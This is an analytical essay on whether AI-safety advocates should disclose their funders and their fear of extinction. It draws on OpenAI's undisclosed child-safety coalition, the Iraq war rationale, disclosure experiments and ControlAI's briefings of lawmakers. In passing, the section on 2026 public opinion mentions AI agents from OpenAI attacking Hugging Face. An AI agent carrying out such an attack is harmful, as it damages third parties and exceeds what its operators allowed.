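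The chief of staff would learn what he needs to know about the ranking from a short statement of the fellow's relevant views. She could write, "I took this job mainly because I think we could lose control of advanced AI. I support limits on using AI to build more powerful AI. For a different view, talk to the economist down the hall." The statement should go to her supervisor, not onto a website. Her office should ask every fellow what they most want Congress to do about AI and why. TechCongress already publishes its fellows' interests, but readers can't tell from a topic such as "export controls" whether a fellow wants more of them.

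A statement can become outdated, and some fellows will write bland ones. Both she and the man from the cloud company could truthfully write "I care about safe and beneficial AI." The chief of staff would do better to ask a follow-up question than to make the form longer.

A duty to answer when asked is the least burdensome rule. The former Conjecture employee settled on much the same rule for ties to effective altruism. But it works only if somebody thinks to ask. A funder list would help, because a chief of staff who sees an unfamiliar foundation on it has a reason to ask what the foundation wants and whether the fellow agrees.

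For a fellow in a senator's office, a reasonable minimum would be a public list of funders, a private statement and honest answers, with recusal for the narrow conflicts. A think-tank analyst doesn't need the private statement, because she can name the funder in her report, as NBC did in its story, and explain there the concern that led to her conclusion, so that readers can criticise it.

An agency fellow needs more protection, since she might lose her placement if she answers questions about AI takeover honestly. Her supervisor can ask which danger a particular recommendation is meant to address without asking about her wider beliefs. If she has proposed limits on AI that builds its own successors, the agency will need that answer anyway to justify the rule.

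## What does it cost when an undisclosed motive comes to light?

A supervisor can allow for a policy fellow's fear of AI takeover if she tells him about it at the start. If he hears about it from a reporter two years later, he has to work out which of her memos it affected and what else she might have left out. People who keep quiet about their main reason often accept this risk because they expect to lose more by being open. There is little direct evidence on whether AI safety advisers are right about that, and the best evidence comes from a company, a war and experiments on persuasion.

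### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

The clearest AI case involves OpenAI and child safety. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that October. The bill's co-sponsor, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required companies to check users' ages and banned advertising aimed at children, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

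OpenAI's support for the measure was therefore public from the start. Its role in the group that promoted the measure was harder to see, though anyone who knew where to look could have found it. In *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, a post on a VPN company's blog summarizing local reporting, Zukas (2026) says that three OpenAI lawyers formed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition the day before the announcement. Two weeks later, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary signed a state form, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), that included "sponsored by OpenAI" in the coalition's name. The *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, from California's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC, lists OpenAI as the only major contributor in support of the measure, with $10 million.

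Many of the child-safety groups that the coalition approached didn't know to check whether OpenAI was involved. In February the coalition's organisers emailed them about a measure "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March the coalition's public affairs firms asked groups to endorse general principles on child safety, this time without the small print naming OpenAI. The coalition's website didn't mention OpenAI either. It launched on 17 March with 14 organisations listed as members.

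The San Francisco Standard broke the story on 1 April, in *Kids groups say they didn't know OpenAI was behind their child safety coalition*. Two of the 14 organisations had resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. One nonprofit leader, quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join once he found out. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children. State assembly members whom the organisers had named as collaborators told the Standard that they hadn't discussed any bill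 with the coalition.

The nonprofit leader made much the same distinction that philosophers make between lying and misleading. Common Sense did sponsor the measure, but its name reassured people who might have been wary of OpenAI's. The organisers also couldn't use the adviser's excuse that her real concern takes too long to explain, because they only had to name OpenAI.

OpenAI didn't reply to Gizmodo. The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* attributes one statement to both OpenAI and coalition members: "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation." The statement responds to criticism that the measure was weak but doesn't explain why the emails left out the funder. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that groups working on AI policy should "be honest about whom they represent" and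 shouldn't astroturf, which means passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one. The document didn't mention the coalition, whose website had struck Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence, as a classic case of astroturfing.

O'Leary had demanded this kind of openness from others. When OpenAI subpoenaed small nonprofits that opposed its plans to become a for-profit company, she accused the nonprofits of dodging the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk or Meta.

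The Standard had exposed only the funder, and people inferred the motive, with some reason. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. Gizmodo pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, also leads a company that sells age verification. But these interests don't prove that OpenAI was indifferent to children, just as grants don't prove that effective altruists are indifferent to China's army. OpenAI may well have wanted both safer chatbots and fewer lawsuits, but keeping its name out of the emails made the more cynical explanation easier to believe.

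The exposure did fairly little measurable harm to OpenAI. The coalition lost two members and a possible third. The measure never reached the ballot, but the exposure didn't cause that, since its backers had already turned to the legislature when the story broke. A week later, Golin dismissed OpenAI's next proposal on child safety as an attempt to "generate some good PR", in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). In May, OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, which Fairplay supports. Golin said this showed the bill's momentum, but Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026) stressed that parents and advocates deserved more attention than technology companies. He might have said all this anyway, since he already had little trust in such companies.

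OpenAI also kept its place in the debate. In August, it wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a new bill on children and chatbots (OpenAI, 2026), which lawmakers of both parties passed, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. A company with OpenAI's money and lobbyists can survive a week of bad press, but an adviser whom officials consult only because they trust her might not.

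Unclear sponsorship created problems even for OpenAI employees who had no part in the lobbying. In May 2026, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify its links to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president helps fund. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a technical researcher, Shantanu Jain, who was glad to have the company's June statement to show to congressional staff. His relief may have been premature, because the director of one of the network's groups had told Transformer that OpenAI was among his funders. OpenAI denied this. Similarly, a staffer who feels deceived by one policy fellow may become suspicious of the others.

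### The agreed reason for the Iraq war

In May 2003, a few weeks after American forces took Baghdad, US deputy defense secretary Paul Wolfowitz discussed the case for war with Sam Tanenhaus of Vanity Fair. He said that, for bureaucratic reasons, officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason for war because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on". Many newspapers reported this as an admission that the weapons were a pretext.

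The Pentagon then published its own transcript, in which Wolfowitz immediately goes on to say that there had always been three fundamental concerns: the weapons, Iraq's support for terrorism, and its government's criminal treatment of its own people. He added a fourth, the connection between the first two. He thought the suffering of Iraqis was a reason to help them, but not enough by itself to justify risking American lives on that scale. Officials disagreed most about terrorism, which left the weapons as the remaining reason.

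Wolfowitz also told Tanenhaus that the United States could now take nearly all its troops out of Saudi Arabia, where their presence had helped al-Qaeda recruit. Some reports treated this as another secret motive, but in the transcript he describes it as a change since the war, which is weaker evidence of why he wanted the war.

The war's supporters hadn't hidden the other reasons. Congress listed Iraq's support for terrorism and its repression of civilians in the October 2002 resolution authorising the war. If Wolfowitz's colleagues believed what they said about the weapons, they were at step 2 of the five-step scale, which is giving one reason first. They also resemble Sunstein's judges, who look for a reason they can share and leave their other disagreements unresolved.

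But the shared reason was false. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which had searched Iraq on behalf of the US government, reported that the country had no stockpiles of these weapons when the war began. Gallup found that about three in ten Americans thought in mid-2003 that the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about the weapons, and that half thought so by April 2005.

That loss of trust can't be attributed to the choice of a lead reason. By 2005 no one had found the weapons, and well over a thousand American soldiers had died. If inspectors had found stocks of nerve gas, few people would remember Wolfowitz's interview. The comparison with AI policy is also loose because the officials who argued for the war relied on secret intelligence that the public couldn't check, and because a country can't undo an invasion the way it can repeal a testing law.

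The comparison does hold when the lead reason fails, because the other reasons then lose credibility. Suppose Congress passes the adviser's testing law because of bioweapons, and a careful study then finds that chatbots give novices almost no help with pathogens. She now says the law is also needed to prevent loss of control. She has believed this all along, but to the staffer it sounds like an excuse, much as talk of democracy in Iraq did after the search for weapons failed. Passing the test of sufficiency won't help her, because the reason that was sufficient no longer holds. If she had given both reasons at the first meeting, she could point to her notes from it.

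### Suspicion and disclosure in experiments

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested campaigns like OpenAI's coalition by showing people messages from groups whose public-spirited names concealed a corporate sponsor. The messages shifted opinion as long as the sponsor stayed hidden. When the researchers revealed it, the gains faded and people thought worse of the company. A company that doesn't expect to be exposed can therefore still have reason to use a front group.

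*When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Forehand and Grier, 2003) examined how people respond to companies that announce good works. People thought less of a company when it claimed to be acting only for the public's benefit and they could easily see what it stood to gain. If the company admitted that it would benefit too, this penalty disappeared. That is some support for giving both reasons openly, but everybody already assumes that companies want to sell things. An adviser who says she fears human extinction may be telling the staffer something much more surprising.

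Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked 147 students to play a guessing game. Some estimated how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly. Others, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers for the guesser's accuracy and others for getting the guesser to guess high. Only some guessers knew when an adviser had a reason to exaggerate.

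| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, without telling the guesser | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, and the guesser knew | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3 for the others. But their advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, more than the extra discount, and the guessers earned less with disclosure than without it. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

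For the fellow and her chief of staff, this is a reason not to expect a disclosure form to solve the problem. She might write "I worry about loss of control" on the form and then feel entitled to push harder in her memos. He might trust everything she says a little less, without knowing how much less he should. But the coin game exaggerates the problem in one way, because its advisers gained directly when the guesser was wrong. Someone who fears AI takeover wants her senator to be right about it, and has to keep working with him.

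Face-to-face disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser admitted a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would have looked like calling the adviser corrupt. The pressure was weaker when people heard about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. A public list of funders therefore has an advantage over a disclosure at the start of a meeting.

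People who disclose also lose credibility, even if their work is good. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American doctors to judge invented drug trials. When a drug company appeared to have paid for the trial, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when the government had paid. The doctors marked down rigorous trials as well as sloppy ones. An adviser therefore has reason to expect officials to discount her work once they know who funds it.

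### Does open advocacy cost experts their credibility?

Scientists have long worried that people will stop believing their research if they also campaign. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a post by an invented climate scientist, ranging from only reporting information to backing a specific policy. People found him about equally credible in five of the six, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the versions affected trust in climate scientists as a group.

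An expert's credibility seems to depend more on what she advocates than on whether she advocates. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) extended the test to flu, marijuana and severe weather as well as climate change, with 2,453 Americans. Scientists lost credibility on some topics, mainly when the solution they favoured was controversial. What people thought of a scientist's motives also affected how far they believed her.

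Taking a party's side can do much more damage. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some of 4,260 Americans that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. Biden supporters' views of the journal hardly changed. This may be the most relevant of the three experiments for an adviser in Washington in late 2026, because the president has made fear of AI takeover partisan by calling it a hoax.

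All three studies tested advocacy that was open from the start, so they don't show whether being open is better than being found out. Their participants were also members of the public, while the adviser needs the trust of a few dozen officials. Some advocates, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that concealment backfires. A rough calculation shows what would determine whether it does.

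Suppose that being open about takeover would cost the adviser 10 units of influence over her career, in meetings she doesn't get, and that exposure would cost her 50. Keeping quiet then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10/50, or 20%. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody finds out, the total chance after *n* years is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 19% after four years and 23% after five. On these invented figures, silence makes sense for a two-year fellowship and is a mistake for a long career. If exposure also costs her colleagues 50 units between them, and she counts their losses as she counts her own, the threshold falls to 10%, which she passes in the third year. A fellow who considers only her own placement will therefore keep quiet more often than is good for the field.

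### What happened when critics attacked AI safety

Critics used funding ties against people in AI safety in 2023 and again in 2026, when the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini wrote in Fortune that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the attacks of September 2026 began, citing the Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If exposure were very damaging, one might expect public concern about AI to have fallen.

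The 63% that Forlini reports doesn't show that hidden motives do little damage. Forlini doesn't compare it with an earlier answer to the same question, so it can't show that concern grew. Even if concern did grow, other events that month may have contributed. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic got more than 100 million views in a day on X, according to the newsletter Obsolete, and people were still absorbing the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Altman and Dario Amodei were also giving warnings. One poll figure can't separate the possibility that concern might have risen further without the administration's campaign from the possibility that the campaign might have drawn attention to the danger.

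The September attacks were also a poor test of the effect of exposing a hidden motive, because Coxon and Amodei had already made public the belief that officials were attacking. A staffer who discovers that a trusted adviser kept such a belief from her may react quite differently from a voter who hears the Pentagon insult a philosophy.

A more basic problem is that the poll measured opinions of AI, not of the people who warn about it. Someone can think AI might destroy humanity and still regard effective altruists as a sinister clique. Suppose 40 congressional offices take the adviser's calls in August, and 15 of them stop in October after reading about her funders. She would have lost more than a third of her access, but national concern about AI could rise in the same two months, and polls would not show her loss. Forlini also mentions that attacks on the movement could break up the agreement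 on AI rules that was starting to form between the parties.

Organisations can survive this kind of attention. Horizon was still recruiting fellows for 2027, about three years after Politico's articles about its funding. But its survival shows little about which offices turned its fellows away, or whether people stopped asking for the opinions of those who got in. To test whether the articles made offices less willing to take Horizon fellows, one could compare offices that had hosted one before the articles with similar offices that had hosted fellows from other programmes, and count how many in each group took another.

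## Does naming extinction openly work worse than leading with accepted concerns?

If the adviser states her fear of extinction openly, nobody can expose it later, but this helps her only if people keep listening. When she returns to the Senate with her testing bill, she can talk only about bioweapons, start with bioweapons and then say that she worries even more about losing control of AI, or open with extinction.

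In experiments on the public, messages about extinction have mostly performed worse than messages about other concerns. But campaigners who raised extinction with lawmakers report that the conversations went much better than colleagues had predicted.

### What moves the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI rules. There were three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling.

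Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a frame close to the adviser's own, did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and extinction as least compelling, and extinction scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

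This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. Suppose 40% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 35% after reading about extinction. Extinction would rank lower but still be a useful message. The test also measured how compelling people found each message, not whether they acted on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

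A March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes the trial. The lab registered its plans in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

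The 14 is a score on an index, not the percentage of people willing to act. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many people signed after reading about extinction.

The essay is also not fully reliable on other people's research. It reports that Seismic's surveys found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's 2025 survey among polls showing such concern steady at around 60%.

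Social Change Lab had no obvious reason to want the extinction framing to do badly. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it offered its research to a future AI safety movement and regretted that protests about AI had stayed scattered and local. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders and says the lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. A sceptic might link these ties to the high score for environmental concerns, though the lab registered its plans in advance, which left it less room to favour a result. The proposal also acknowledges that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a real campaign.

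Trippenbach and his colleagues suggest three reasons why naming extinction does badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach's team acknowledges that it hasn't tested them on AI.

According to the essay, anger was the only emotion in Social Change Lab's trial that predicted action. That would help explain why environmental concerns did so well, since it is easier for residents to be angry with a company building a data centre near them than with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

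Seismic's surveys suggest that few people put AI near the top of their concerns. In June 2025, Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. When asked specifically about AI, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

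All this research predates September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. If messages about extinction did badly because the risk seemed remote, they may do better now that people have heard about AI agents attacking a real company. Nobody has repeated the message tests since then.

### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

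Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. If the critics are right, the adviser could weaken her case on bioweapons by adding that she fears an AI takeover.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

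Reading about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they considered more likely whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

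The participants came from an online panel that the researchers balanced for ideology and gender, so they may not represent the public. But the experiments are fairly good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

Institutions may be more easily distracted than individuals, since a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between chatbots and extinction, while a voter can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's complaint about extinction warnings in Brussels was about this institutional distraction, so the experiments don't answer it.

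### What British lawmakers did

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers on extinction risk, and 112 had backed its campaign. These included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that she had heard politicians would never support such a strongly worded statement, but about one in three of those she met in the early meetings did. Most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and many were glad of the chance to ask basic questions. She warns that parliamentarians are polite to visitors, so she paid more attention to whether they signed than to what they said.

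One campaigner starts by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. Then she explains how developers build AI and why they might lose control of it. She doesn't open with her own claim that AI could kill everyone because a lawmaker would ask how, and few would take a campaigner's word for it.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which lawmakers sign, has three paragraphs. The first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. The second says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and the third calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The campaign therefore gives both extinction and security as reasons, with extinction first. A lawmaker who doubts that AI will kill everyone could still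 sign in good conscience, because the first paragraph only reports what those experts have said about extinction risk.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. They found that about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. That rate excludes people who signed without a meeting, and the politicians who agreed to meet were probably more open to the subject than the rest.

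The two writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest in recent British political history. It looks less unusual if we count only MPs, who made up about half of the 93 supporters at Westminster:

| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
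| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| The People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

The other three campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Their issues were already familiar, and the Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI had about three people briefing British politicians and no contacts in Parliament when it started. Its record shows that MPs will put their names to a statement that mentions extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction recruits them faster than other causes do.

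### Did they make it a priority?

One critic of the campaign counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters and looked up five of them at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or comments on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The critic doubted that any MP ranked AI takeover among their top five issues. Thirty-three MPs had also recently signed a parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots, especially to children, so about as many MPs had backed an accepted concern as had backed the campaign.

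The originator of ControlAI's plan replied that the point was that the many experts who had said politicians couldn't hear about extinction were wrong. The campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. The critic wasn't very impressed, because the Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day.

In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza and a co-author report that it had 11 co-sponsors from three parties, and that the Commons hadn't yet considered it when they wrote. Proposing an amendment takes more commitment than signing a statement, but it's still far from passing a law.

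The amendment relies mostly on the language of security. ControlAI (2026) quotes the amendment's description of superintelligent AI, which begins with the threat to national security but also includes the danger that such systems could "escape human oversight". In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading a push for that recognition through ControlAI. ControlAI's Canadian campaign also combines the two concerns. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* summarises a declaration that compares the extinction risk to nuclear war and calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority.

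ControlAI has therefore succeeded by combining extinction and security arguments, so its successes are poor evidence about how well extinction arguments work alone. They are better evidence that an advocate can use the security frame and still mention extinction.

ControlAI had also tried using an accepted concern alone, in an earlier campaign against deepfakes, which it said enabled fraud and sexual abuse. A critic thought the campaign exaggerated the harm and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. The originator of ControlAI's later plan denied that the campaign was misleading and defended its arguments, but also said that the group's results improved noticeably once it concentrated on briefing lawmakers about extinction. ControlAI changed its methods as well as its message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message.

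### Does this carry over to Washington?

The best-documented American experience is Akash Wasil's 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in 2023. He listed loss of control among other threats, and most staffers heard him out politely and then did nothing. Before the meetings, according to Akash and hath, he asked other people working on AI governance about their experience with congressional staff, and the vast majority had never spoken to any. The common view that Congress would laugh at talk of extinction was therefore based on very few attempts to raise the subject there.

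Akash's meetings don't show that raising extinction was the problem, because he had no comparison group of staffers who heard only about terrorism. Staffers may ignore a visitor's request because they are busy, their boss sits on the wrong committee, or the visitor has no bill to offer.

ControlAI has since started giving briefings in Washington. By spring 2026 it had met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, but lgonza and the co-author don't assess how well those meetings worked.

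British advocates also have an advantage over Americans. García Martínez could quote Peter Kyle's Munich speech on the danger of losing control of AI, while an adviser in Washington faces a president who calls that danger a hoax. A Republican staffer who privately agrees with García Martínez may not want to say so in a memo, and a method that worked on Conservative peers in 2025 might not work on him.

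### The argument against substitute issues

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares gives four objections to people who share that fear but talk instead about job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use.

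His first objection is that it isn't honest, and that people notice. He says arguments about an issue the speaker considers secondary tend not to quite make sense, so listeners conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. With the adviser's three-clause bill, for example, a staffer could reasonably wonder why a bioweapons bill limits how companies use AI to build new models.

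Soares also thinks the substitution is unnecessary. At one dinner, people worried about AI raised the danger of AI-assisted terrorists. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, possibly within three years. The advocates had held back a concern he already shared. But officials who dine with Soares are probably more worried about superintelligence than most.

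The third objection is that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorists wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. Soares says he and Yudkowsky spent years watching acquaintances in policy promote such issues, and that as far as they can tell it achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. So far, though, campaigns that name extinction haven't achieved anything that would prevent it either. The last objection is that there may not be time to move people gradually from concern about familiar dangers to concern about extinction.

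Soares concedes that the issues overlap and that pointing out the overlap could win more support. He also says that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics. He objects to people hiding their views, and his objections are much weaker against an adviser who talks about bioweapons because she thinks they are dangerous and then names the risk she fears more.

One endorsement of the book suggests that arguing openly about extinction can win support even from someone who doubts the premise. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction. He added that his doubt might reflect a failure of imagination, and that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. An adviser who left out extinction because she expected a general to reject it would have missed this kind of support.

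### The case for a different first sentence

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that AI laws need voters' support as well as lawmakers' goodwill, because AI companies can delay a law, weaken it while officials draft it and lobby for its repeal. It also argues that politicians will resist this pressure only if voters care, and that voters won't organise around extinction.

The essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. More than 1,800 people signed the petition, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison overstates the difference in support, because signing a petition is much easier than marching. Still, according to the essay, more than 800 local groups oppose data centres in the United States, and no extinction campaign has a comparable following.

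According to the essay, laws about familiar harms can expand. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful content Instagram had shown her. The essay credits such campaigns with helping to produce Britain's Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator broad powers that ministers have since extended. A law that began with protecting children from chatbots might likewise create the testing and incident reporting that people who fear an AI takeover also want. The essay calls this overlap its least proven claim.

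Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument and acknowledge how it could fail. Public anger might produce only age limits on chatbots, which would calm people without creating a regulator able to examine dangerous models. They think campaigners would have to keep linking each familiar harm to the need for wider rules. That is difficult for campaigners who never mention the wider danger.

The essay praises ControlAI for raising extinction with parliamentarians, so it doesn't recommend silence on the subject. It also suggests that a parent who starts by worrying about AI companions may come to understand the larger problem. One reader, who considers extinction risk massively overblown, replied that they would join a movement about present harms but not one devoted solely to extinction. Leading with concerns about children might bring this reader in, but they might leave later when they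 learn that the organisers fear extinction most.

### Why both can be right

The message tests and ControlAI's results would conflict only if they measured the same thing, but they differ in audience, format and outcome:

| Evidence | Audience | What people received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | American public | One-line messages, four at a time | Which message they preferred |
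| Social Change Lab | British public | Something to read about a harm | Willingness to act, and a petition |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Online panel, US and UK | Five headlines and introductions | Beliefs about AI's dangers |
| ControlAI | British lawmakers | A briefing of about 45 minutes | A signature |
| Akash | Congressional staffers | A meeting | Interest, and occasionally help |

A lawmaker in a 45-minute meeting, unlike someone reading a one-line message, can ask how AI could escape control, look at the list of worried scientists, and object that company heads are only promoting their products. Extinction needs more explanation than job losses do, so arguments about extinction should do relatively better in a long meeting than in a short message.

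People can also believe in a danger without acting on it. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't mean they would go to a protest. A lawmaker can sign a statement without making AI a priority, and one who does make it a priority may still lack the votes to pass a law. Warnings about extinction could therefore be effective for collecting signatures but not for getting people to protest.

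Finally, the message tests compared extinction with other themes, but ControlAI did not. Even if almost half of lawmakers sign after a briefing on extinction, the share could be 70% or only 20% after one on child safety.

The best strategy also depends on what the adviser is trying to win. Suppose she visits 40 Senate offices about her three-clause bill. An AI company will later offer to drop its opposition if senators remove the limits on using AI to build its successors. With invented percentages, her results might look like this:

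| Approach | Offices that back the bill | Share of those that defend the limits | Offices that defend the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons only | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Bioweapons first, then loss of control | 16 | 50% | 8 |
| Extinction first | 8 | 75% | 6 |

If she only wants a testing law, she should talk only about bioweapons. If the limits matter most to her, the second approach is best, even though she would start with four fewer supporters. With other percentages, leading with extinction could work best. The message tests give some idea of what the first column might be for the public, but nobody has measured the second, where the harm from not mentioning extinction would appear.

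### First is not the same as only

Much of the argument over extinction confuses the choice of which reason to give first with the choice of whether to give the other at all. Soares attacks people who hide their concern about extinction, and the essay mainly attacks those who open with it. The adviser could satisfy both by starting with bioweapons and stating her main fear before she leaves. García Martínez introduces extinction by citing other people's authority, but also tells fellow campaigners that they are "not doing anyone any favours" by concealing that they believe in it.

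Giving both reasons is easier in a meeting than in an advertisement. A 15-second video about chatbots and children has no room for a second reason, and most viewers will never visit the sponsor's website. A campaign could still describe its full aims on its sign-up page, so people can read them before giving their name or money. That would also protect the campaign from supporters who later feel tricked.

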